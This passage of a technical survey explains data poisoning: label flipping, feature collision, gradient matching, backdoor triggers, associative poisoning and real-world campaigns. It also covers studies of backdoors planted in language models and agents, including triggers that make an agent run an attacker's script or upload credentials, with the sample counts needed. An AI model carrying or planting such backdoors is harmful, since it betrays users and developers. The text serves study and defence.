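The employer can reduce that by sending each image to three randomly chosen annotators and taking the majority label. The same 100,000 labels then cover only 33,333 images, but the conspirators control an image's label only if at least two of them are assigned to it. The chance of that is about 0.007% per image, so they can expect to control the labels of two or three images in the whole dataset. This assumes the annotators are 500 different people. If the employer hires them online without checking, one attacker may hold dozens of the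 accounts, which is again a Sybil attack.

Automatic labelling involves no human annotator. The captions in LAION-400M, for example, come from the text that accompanied each picture on its web page, so whoever wrote the page also wrote the label. The same is true of the text that language models train on. An attacker who controls a page when the collector visits can therefore choose the label, whereas someone who buys the domain afterwards cannot change the old caption.

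Synthetic data can turn one poisoned submission into several poisoned samples. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that trains a safety classifier on machine-written variants of the attacks it receives, with an average of three variants per attack. A developer who limits submissions to such a system has to multiply that limit by three to get the limit on poisoned samples, or by more if the generator is set to write more variants.

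### Campaigns outside the laboratory

People have been trying to poison commercial AI systems in public for some time. A false answer from one of these systems usually doesn't prove that they succeeded, though press reports often treat it as proof. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so one that repeats a false page may have just read it. To show that training caused the answer, someone would have to switch off web search, ask again, and compare the new answer with that of a model trained without the false material.

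For some campaigns, the only evidence is that people published the material. Artists use Nightshade to make their images harder for AI systems to learn from, through changes that people hardly notice. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to what the project calls a practically endless supply of poisoned data, mostly faulty computer code. According to Futurism, its members say they want to damage machine intelligence because they consider it a threat to humanity. The data is clearly easy to produce, but it is not publicly known whether AI companies have trained on any of it or filtered it out.

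In another case, there is good evidence that chatbots retrieved the planted content at run time. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, they almost certainly found the page by searching, because a day is far too short for developers to collect it, train a model on it and release the result.

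In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI search summary showed users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group with about 46,000 followers that invents absurd news for AI systems to pick up. AdNews says the model absorbed the posts. But the Russian outlet RTVI's *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа* reports that the summary linked to an article on a fake local news site, which again suggests a live search.

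That site had based its article on the group's posts, and The A.V. Club's *Pranksters successfully trick DuckDuckGo's AI into telling people Trump died of rabies* jokes that this passed for corroboration. A rule that trusts whatever several websites say can fail in this way, and the pranksters may not even have had to build the second site. DuckDuckGo admitted that it had been fooled and promised changes. Reddit took no action against the group, which it regards as satire.

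The Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, has more serious aims. ExecutiveGov cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes a coordinated attempt by the network to get AI models to reproduce Russian propaganda. It also mentions follow-up research by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, which found that popular chatbots cite the network's domains. These citations also suggest that the chatbots retrieved the material from the web, but they are weaker evidence because a model can sometimes reproduce a web address from its training data.

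None of these reports includes a comparison that would show whether training on the material had an effect. The cases do show that people are willing to publish such material in quantity, at very little cost. A developer whose next crawl collected the same pages would be training on them, however the chatbots had used them before.

### Official guidance and law

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), joint guidance on protecting the data used in AI systems. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance covers three risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, a gradual change in the data that can happen without an attacker. Its recommendations include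 quality controls and checks on where data came from, according to ExecutiveGov.

The guidance is advisory, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) directs it mainly at defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Checking the origin of data would help against a swapped picture, but it would help less against a page that was false when its owner first published it, because the records of its origin would be accurate.

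The EU's AI Act requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data of systems that it classes as high-risk, and it mentions data poisoning by name (European Commission, *Article 15*, paragraph 5). The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *Article 15*). Solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, but paragraph 5 does not specify how many poisoned samples a system must withstand.

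## How poisoned samples change a trained model

Each poisoned sample adds a term to the training loss or changes an existing one. Its effect on the trained model depends on how strongly that term shifts the parameters and on how much clean data shifts them in the opposite direction.

### Label flipping

In the simplest attack, the attacker leaves the inputs unchanged and gives some of them wrong labels. In two-label logistic regression, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive if the classifier predicts the example's label and negative if it predicts the other one. During training, the example changes the parameters by an amount proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). For an example classified correctly with m = 4, this factor is 0.018. If an attacker flips the label, the margin becomes −4 and the factor becomes 0.982, about 55 times as large, so one wrong label can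 offset dozens of correct ones.

When an attacker flips labels at random, the wrong labels pull the model in many directions and their effects partly cancel. Khan and Abusaqer found that mislabelling 5% of the training samples lowered logistic regression's accuracy on handwritten digits by 2.4 percentage points. On small images of clothing, a linear support vector machine lost 5.2 points at a poisoning rate of 5%, 6.6 at 10% and 6.0 at 20%. The smaller loss at 20% is probably due to chance, since they used a single random seed. Random forests never lost more than 0.8 points on either dataset. A wrong label mostly changes a tree's predictions for inputs very similar to the mislabelled one, so the other trees usually outvote the error.

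An attacker who concentrates the flips on one kind of input, such as the invoices in the earlier mailbox example, does far more damage there.

### Optimised poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker who can also design the inputs will want the poisoned sample that does the most harm once training is over. For an availability attack with one poisoned sample (x_p, y_p), Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, write the problem as

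maximise L(D_val, θ*) over x_p

where θ* = argmin over θ of L(D_tr ∪ {(x_p, y_p)}, θ)

D_tr is the clean training set, and D_val is a separate set on which the attacker measures the model's errors. The input x_p must stay within set limits, such as valid pixel values. The problem has two levels because the attacker's maximisation contains the learner's minimisation. In a targeted attack, the first line changes so that the attacker minimises the loss on the chosen input, calculated with the label they want the model to give it.

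For a very simple learner, a formula gives the solution to the second level. If the learner only averages 99 clean numbers and one poisoned one, raising the poisoned number by 10 raises the average by 0.1, and the attacker can work this out without training anything. Support vector machines are harder to analyse, but their solution satisfies known equations, which Biggio and colleagues used to calculate how the boundary would shift as they changed the poisoned point.

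A deep neural network has no such shortcut, because its parameters come from thousands of small training steps, each of which depends on the one before. To learn how changing one pixel affects the finished model, the attacker must either retrain the network for every candidate change or trace the effect back through all of training. Early attempts went so badly that an earlier paper, quoted in *MetaPoison* (2020), concluded that neural networks were more resilient to poisoning than other learners.

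*MetaPoison* made the problem manageable by looking only a couple of training steps ahead, from many copies of the network at different stages of training. This produced the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch, but it still required a lot of computation. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) put the amount at roughly 8,900 epochs, or complete passes through the training data, for CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has over a million larger pictures, they estimated more than 500 days on one graphics processor.

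Other attackers drop the second level. Beta Poisoning, which Gulciftci and Gursoy study, blends several examples of one class into an input as typical of that class as possible, then labels it as another class. Finding this input requires no training. The poisoned samples lie in the middle of the class they were blended from, where no straight boundary can separate them from the clean samples around them, so the attack works mainly on linear models.

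### Feature collision

Beta Poisoning requires wrong labels. A clean-label attack must instead make the model learn something false from examples whose labels a careful person would agree with.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this by exploiting the difference between what people and networks see. The early layers of an image classifier turn a picture x into a list of numbers f(x), its features, and the last layer separates the classes with a linear boundary between those features. The attacker chooses a target t, such as one photograph of a fish, and a base image b, such as a dog. They then look for

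p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term brings the new picture's features close to the fish's, the second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and β sets the balance between them. A person sees a dog and labels the picture "dog", but its features are nearly the same as the fish's.

Developers often take a network that someone else has trained and retrain only its last layer, a form of transfer learning that leaves the features fixed. Suppose the new training set includes a poisoned picture labelled "dog" whose features are almost the same as those of a picture of a fish. To classify the poisoned picture as a dog, the learner has to move the decision boundary until that picture is on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too.

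Shafahi and colleagues found that adding one poisoned picture to 1,800 clean pictures of dogs and fish was enough to make the trained model misclassify a chosen test picture. They repeated the attack with each of 1,099 test pictures as the target and succeeded every time, while average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. However, the set-up was unusually favourable to the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training pictures, so it could always fit the poisoned one exactly.

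A single poisoned picture failed when all the layers were retrained, because the early layers changed until the picture had the features of a dog again, while the target's features stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues then made 50 poisoned pictures from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. The network could no longer separate all 50 from the target by their features, so training moved the target's features along with theirs. With 50 poisoned pictures among the 50,000 of CIFAR-10, this attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. The network started from parameters already fitted to the clean pictures.

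These attacks also assumed complete knowledge of the network. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tried to remove that requirement by surrounding the target with several poisoned pictures, so that its features are a weighted average of theirs. A linear layer then gives the target the same weighted average of their scores. If every poisoned picture is on the dog side of the boundary, the target must be there too, wherever the boundary runs. But this is certain only in a network where the target's features are such an average, and in an unknown network they may not be.

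### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues aimed at the training steps themselves. A gradient lists how much the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, and training moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the attacker could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would teach the error directly. In gradient matching, the attacker instead makes small changes to correctly labelled pictures until their combined gradient points in the same direction. The quantity to minimise is

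B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

where g_t is the gradient for the target with the attacker's label and g_p is the sum of the gradients for the poisoned pictures with their correct labels. B is 0 when the two point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The formula ignores the lengths of the gradients, because these vary too much during training to match.

The attacker computes both gradients on one network already trained on clean data and never has to retrain it. This cut the time for ImageNet from more than 500 days to under four hours. But the developer's network starts from random parameters and passes through others during training, and the gradients may not match there. Geiping and colleagues proved that ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss as long as the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. They could not prove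 that the alignment lasts, but when they measured it in a poisoned network, it stayed positive throughout training.

On CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned pictures (1%) made ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, mislabel the target picture in 90% of trials. On ImageNet, poisoning about 640 pictures (0.05%) worked 80% of the time, with no pixel changed by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. Training on a poisoned ImageNet in Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models the attacker could not inspect, gave the target the attacker's label in one of five runs.

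Small details of training strongly affected the attack's success. Developers commonly crop and mirror pictures at random during training, and this alone reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose to about 91% when the attacker simulated the same cropping and mirroring while designing the poison.

### Later tests of clean-label attacks

The published success rates are hard to compare because each attack came with its own test. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first re-created the original set-ups of four attacks and then ran the attacks under a common test. For the common test, they chose targets at random, limited pixel changes to 8 brightness levels, trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over three types of network, only one of which the attacker had access to. In the table, the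 original figure for gradient matching is the one Geiping and colleagues reported.

| Attack | Poisoned samples, original set-up | Success there | Success with 500 poisoned samples, common test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | 92% | 1.3% |
| Surrounding the target | 5 | 88% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | 86% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | 69% | 2.7% |
| Gradient matching | 500 | 90% | 26% |

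So many conditions changed at once that the table doesn't show which ones lowered the success rates, so Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed some of them one at a time. Mirroring the target picture after the attacker had designed the poison cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 7%. This is a serious problem for an attacker who wants to disguise a real object that cameras see from many angles. Some of the poisoned pictures that were supposed to look unaltered were also visibly changed, including a cat that no longer looked like a cat.

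Gradient matching performed best. On the same benchmark, Geiping and colleagues used it successfully in 45% of trials on ResNet-18 but only 8% on an older design, VGG11. Designing the poison against six networks of three types avoided part of this loss, raising the average success rate to 41%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisoning rate at 1%. The attacks' success rates changed considerably and followed no consistent pattern, so two attacks with the same poisoning rate are comparable only if their training sets are the same size.

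### How a backdoor is learned

A backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's output. A simplified linear classifier for handwritten digits shows why it is so easy to learn. Its score for the label "zero" is a weighted sum of pixel values, with black as 0 and white as 1. For a single training image, the gradient for the weight on pixel j is

(predicted probability of "zero" − correct value) × x_j

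where the correct value is 1 for images labelled "zero" and 0 for all others. The bottom-right corner is black in almost every clean digit, so x_j is 0 there and clean digits have no effect on the corner weights. When an attacker stamps a white square of nine pixels in that corner and changes the label to "zero", the stamped images push the nine weights up and nothing pushes them back down.

Suppose the model scores an ordinary image of a seven 6 points lower for "zero" than for "seven". Adding the square to the corner then makes the model choose "zero" if the nine corner weights add more than 6 points in favour of "zero", or about 0.67 each. Without the square, those weights multiply black pixels, which have a value of zero, and add nothing to the score, so accuracy on clean images hardly changes.

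A decision tree can learn this even more directly, by testing whether one corner pixel is white. This helps explain why the random forests in Khan and Abusaqer's experiments were robust to scattered wrong labels but learned the backdoor. The stamped images all share the square, while randomly chosen images with wrong labels have no common feature that a tree could test for. With 400 stamped images among 8,000, the attack success rate was between 98.6% and 100% on digits and between 96.7% and 99.3% on clothing.

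A network is less likely to learn the shortcut when the poisoned samples carry correct labels, because it can classify a picture of a dog labelled "dog" from the dog itself and ignore a small patch in the corner. The clean-label backdoor attack that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested first distorts the picture so that the dog is hard for a network to recognise, then adds the patch, which becomes the easiest evidence to use. The hidden-trigger attack uses feature collision instead. Its poisoned pictures show no patch but have the features of a picture with one, so the trigger first appears when the attacker uses it. Both attacks did badly in the common test, so models do not learn these clean-label backdoors as easily as mislabelled ones.

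### Why availability attacks need larger shares

To lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points, an attacker has to make it misclassify an additional tenth of its inputs. The training set is full of correctly labelled examples of these ordinary inputs, and the attacker may need one poisoned sample for each clean example in that tenth. That would take about 100 poisoned samples in a training set with 1,000 clean ones, and about 100,000 in one with a million.

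Some learners are much easier to damage than this. Biggio and colleagues needed only one well-chosen point among 100 images. Shafahi and colleagues cite a result by Steinhardt and colleagues in which changing 3% of the training set reduced accuracy by 11% despite strong defences. A few badly placed points can shift a boundary that many other inputs depend on. Even so, 3% is 60 times the poisoning rate Geiping and colleagues used to attack single ImageNet pictures.

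A targeted attack needs to change the model only around one input, and a backdoor only where the trigger is present. Correctly labelled photographs of stop signs with yellow notes on them would counteract the backdoor in *BadNets*, but a training set normally contains few or none, so the amount of other clean data matters much less. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, 400 images with random wrong labels reduced accuracy by at most 5.2 points, whereas 400 images stamped with a trigger produced a backdoor that worked at least 96.7% of the time. They tested no poisoning rate below 5%, so a backdoor might need far fewer images.

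Shafahi and colleagues found more direct evidence in neural networks that sparse data helps the attacker. They used 50 poisoned frog images against each airplane image they targeted. The attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. They attribute the difference to the low-confidence airplanes being far from other examples of their class. Those airplanes could also have been close to the boundary with another class, which would make them easier to misclassify whether or not the data around them was sparse.

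If the clean data elsewhere in a training set has little effect on a backdoor, an attacker might need about as many poisoned samples for a large set as for a small one. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) cites evidence of this for language models, where roughly 250 poisoned documents were enough regardless of model or dataset size.

### Indirect poisoning

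When attackers plant a backdoor with mislabelled samples, the training set contains examples of the backdoor behaviour, such as the relabelled stop signs in *BadNets*. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models a response to a secret prompt without including that prompt and response in the training data. They wanted to let dataset owners check whether somebody had trained a model on their data, but they acknowledge that an attacker could use the same method.

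One attack applies gradient matching to text. The attacker computes the gradient that would teach a model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, then searches for other text whose gradient points in the same direction. This search is harder for text than for images because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot change by a small amount. The attacker therefore adjusts the probability of each possible token at each position and draws the final text from those probabilities.

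They inserted the resulting text into the training data of models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters and trained each from scratch. The poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, or fewer than 500,000 of 10 billion for the largest model. They chose the secret response tokens at random from a vocabulary of 49,136 and checked whether each was among the model's 20 most likely continuations. A model that had never seen the poisoned text would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of a match on each token. The largest model was tested on four secret responses of five tokens each, and the probability of it matching as many tokens as it did by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

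That number is overwhelming evidence that the poisoned text changed the model. It doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds, because a token can be among the 20 most likely without being the one the model produces. In the examples Bouaziz and colleagues show, the model gave the secret response after the secret prompt but not after ordinary or random prompts.

The training data also partly revealed the secret. The printed sample of poisoned text contains several words from the secret sequence, including its last two in the right order. But shared words probably do not fully explain the effect, because scattering pairs of prompt and response tokens through random text instead had a much weaker effect on a model with 360 million parameters, with a probability of about 10⁻⁴ compared with 10⁻¹⁴ for gradient matching.

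Larger models were more susceptible, and poisoned text designed on one size of model also worked on other sizes. An attacker would still need the developer's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a similar model to compute gradients on. Simple quality filters catch the poisoned text because it is gibberish, but a developer cannot find the attack by searching the training data for the complete secret prompt and its response.

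### Associative poisoning

A generative model, such as an image generator, learns to produce new examples that resemble its training set, so it also learns which features tend to occur together. Mohus and colleagues change those associations without changing how often each feature occurs.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 portraits, half the people smile, half wear glasses, and the two features are unrelated. An attacker edits 100 portraits of unsmiling people with glasses to add a smile, and 100 portraits of smiling people without glasses to remove the smile.

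| | No glasses, before | No glasses, after | Glasses, before | Glasses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not smiling | 250 | 350 | 250 | 150 |
| Smiling | 250 | 150 | 250 | 350 |

There are still 500 smiles and 500 pairs of glasses, but 70% of the people with glasses now smile, compared with 30% of those without. If u and v are the shares of pictures with each feature and the two were unrelated before the attack, Mohus and colleagues' formula for the new correlation is

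r = ε / √(u(1 − u)v(1 − v))

where ε is the share of pictures added to the group that has both features. Here ε is 0.1 and r is 0.4.

In tests on two image generators, using collections of face and food pictures, the generated pictures showed the altered associations between features, while the frequency of each feature and the quality of the pictures stayed about the same. The attacker needs to know the dataset and be able to edit it, but does not need to know the model or control its training. A person looking at any one generated portrait would see nothing wrong. The harm would come later, for example if a hospital trained a diagnostic model on synthetic images with a false link between two features.

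The attacker must edit the same share of the dataset however large it is. The example required edits to 200 of 1,000 pictures, so the same correlation in a million pictures would require edits to 200,000. Linking rare features takes fewer edits. If each feature occurs in only 2% of pictures, the formula gives an ε of 0.0078 for the same correlation, so the attacker has to edit about 1.6% of the dataset, which is still almost 16,000 pictures in a million.

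## How many poisoned samples a language model backdoor needs

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large amount of text, mostly scraped from the web. They then turn it into an assistant by post-training it on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of example conversations and preferences. An attacker who publishes web pages can usually poison only the pretraining data, so the backdoor has to survive post-training to be of any use.

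### A fixed share of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The attacker wrote 0.1% of this data, or 100 million tokens. Three of the four attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour a product or a false claim.

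Every backdoor except the one for harmful compliance had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it also persisted when Zhang and colleagues cut the poisoning rate to 0.001%.

If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the training data, larger models are safer than smaller ones, because developers tend to train them on more data and an attacker must then supply more poisoned tokens. The common Chinchilla-optimal guideline is about 20 tokens per parameter. In a training set of a trillion tokens, a 0.1% share is a billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues' experiment could not show whether larger models are safer, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

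### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the training set. The figure of 250 documents that Mohus and colleagues cite comes from this paper. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of data, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much data. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

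Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to reproduce Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. To measure its effect, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. The perplexity of a text with T tokens is

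perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(token t | the tokens before it))

where p is the probability a language model gives to each token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The trained models' ordinary output scored roughly 10 to 50, and Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the score by more than 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at all of them with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the number of tokens an attacker would need if the attack required poisoning 0.1% of the training data.

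| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Zhang and colleagues had already come close to such small amounts. Their lowest successful poisoning rate was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, which is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of this length.

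Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published curves showing when each model learned the backdoor. With 500 poisoned documents in the training set, perplexity began to climb in all four models after 20–25% of training, when they had seen 100 to 125 of those documents. With 250, it began to climb after the models had seen roughly 110 to 190. The minimum for this attack may therefore be well below 250, but nobody tested a number between 100 and 250.

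With 250 poisoned documents, the 600-million-parameter model was the last to learn the backdoor and learned it most weakly, ending with an increase of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. Its poisoning rate was about 22 times that of the largest model, so if dilution were the deciding factor, it should have learned the backdoor first and most strongly.

Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean data they are trained on. Souly and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bowen and colleagues that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise describes a comparison in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

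The extra runs on the two smaller models help to separate the two effects. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. This covers only a fourfold difference in clean data, and no model trained on more than 40 tokens per parameter. A small model trained on much more data would be a harder test of the attack.

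### Other behaviours and other stages of training

Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They added it by resuming pretraining of the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the Pythia family, whose developers released saved copies from throughout training. Poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5% gave similar attack success rates once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

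Another test used copies of the model that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean data. A batch is the group of examples, here 1,024, used for one parameter update. All three copies had learned the backdoor after four fully poisoned batches, so quadrupling the earlier clean data made no visible difference.

Four full batches contain 4,096 examples, far more than 250. One reason for the difference may be that the poisoned examples were packed into whole batches. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and 100 poisoned examples in one batch produce only one update. They expect this to matter little in a real attack, because the poisoned pages would be scattered through the training set.

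They then moved to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available assistant, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For every poisoned example, the dataset also contained a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal. The rest was between 1,000 and 100,000 harmless examples, and this hundredfold range had little effect on the attack. The formula they fitted to the results is

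attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 50%, it gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The number hardly changes while the poisoning rate falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same results, so it is not safe to use this one for much larger datasets.

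GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, behaved similarly. The German backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings therefore can't know in advance exactly how many are needed.

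### What later clean training does

A backdoor can fade if training continues on clean data. Souly and colleagues used three different mixtures of clean and poisoned batches to train the German backdoor into Pythia until it worked nearly every time, then continued training each model on clean data for at least 1,700 updates. The success rate fell slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 updates. With only three cases, they drew no conclusion about which mixture produces the longest-lasting backdoor.

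Clean training can also help the attacker by making a developer less likely to discover the backdoor by accident. Right after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected those mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

The backdoor faded more in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate on Llama close to zero, however many poisoned examples there were.

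Examples that contradict the backdoor work much faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching their poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought GPT-3.5-turbo's attack success rate below 30%, and 2,000 brought Pythia's to almost zero. This was easy because they knew which behaviour to train against. Ordinary safety training does something similar for harmful requests, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' harmful-compliance backdoor did not survive it. Few developers would think of training a model not to write gibberish, and that backdoor did survive. (Deliberate ways of removing backdoors belong to "Finding and removing poison after training".)

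### What the 2025 experiments left open

The largest model had 13 billion parameters. Anthropic said it was unclear how far the trend would hold for larger models, or whether it applied to more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code.

During pretraining, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors that produced gibberish or German, rather than harmful behaviour. This was partly because a backdoor that removes refusals cannot be measured right after pretraining, when a model has not yet learned to refuse and will continue a harmful text anyway. Such a backdoor shows up only after post-training, and they did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training.

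Public accounts often omitted these limits. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* reported that this small amount of data can disrupt models "regardless of their size". Davies and Gal (2025), two of the co-authors, had already used similar wording, "regardless of model size or training data volume", in an announcement with the same title as the paper. The experiments showed that 250 documents gave models of up to 13 billion parameters a gibberish backdoor, measured at the end of pretraining. This is narrower than the claim a reader could easily take from these accounts, that 250 web pages can permanently corrupt any model. "Permanently" is wrong, because related backdoors faded under clean training.

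An attacker also has to get the 250 documents past a developer's filters. Anthropic argued that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data, and pointed out that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could always make that page longer.

### Harmful actions by agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a harmful backdoor in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, then put it through three stages of post-training on clean data.

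The main experiments used a poisoning rate of 0.1%. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user might type innocently. Each agent had 32 attempts at every request, and the attack counted as a success if at least one attempt contained the malicious command. By that measure, the attack worked on 92.7% of requests for the model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. The largest model produced the command in 50.9% of individual attempts. All three models trained on the same number and the same share of poisoned documents, so this is fairly clean evidence that larger models are more susceptible.

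How the attacker wrote the documents mattered even more. Those results came from ordinary-looking prose, such as software change notes, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Poisoned documents that imitated conversations with an agent, similar to those Zhang and colleagues used, reached only 3.2% on the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a conversational pattern more easily than a belief.

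A harmful backdoor planted in pretraining can therefore survive post-training, a possibility Souly and colleagues had left open. But the 0.1% poisoning rate required a lot of documents, roughly 500,000 judging by the counts that Hu and colleagues give for lower rates. They also tried far fewer poisoned documents, on training sets that grew with the model. Their second trigger was a rare string of punctuation hidden in text the agent reads. The table gives the percentage of requests on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all post-training. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

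| Parameters | Training tokens | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare string | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Rare string | 0 | – | 20.8 |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | – | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | File path | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | File path | 0 | 0 | – |
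| 4 billion | 100 billion | File path | 0 | – | – |

The zeros for 250 documents do not necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues used shorter documents. Theirs averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained only 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier study. The closest match is 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens. Even then the backdoor rarely worked, succeeding for 1.4% of requests within 32 attempts, or in 0.07% of single attempts. The few hundred documents that produced gibberish are not enough for this behaviour, at least not after post-training.

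The table cannot show whether this harder backdoor needs a fixed number or a fixed share of poisoned documents. With 50,000 poisoned documents, success went from 0.6% to 20.8% and back to 0.8% as the models grew, which fits neither. Each figure comes from a single run, and results vary widely by chance. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, three runs of the largest model with the rare string differed only in their random seed, but their success rates ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

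Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) compared more runs in *SilentCall*, because fine-tuning takes less compute. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. The backdoor made an agent upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

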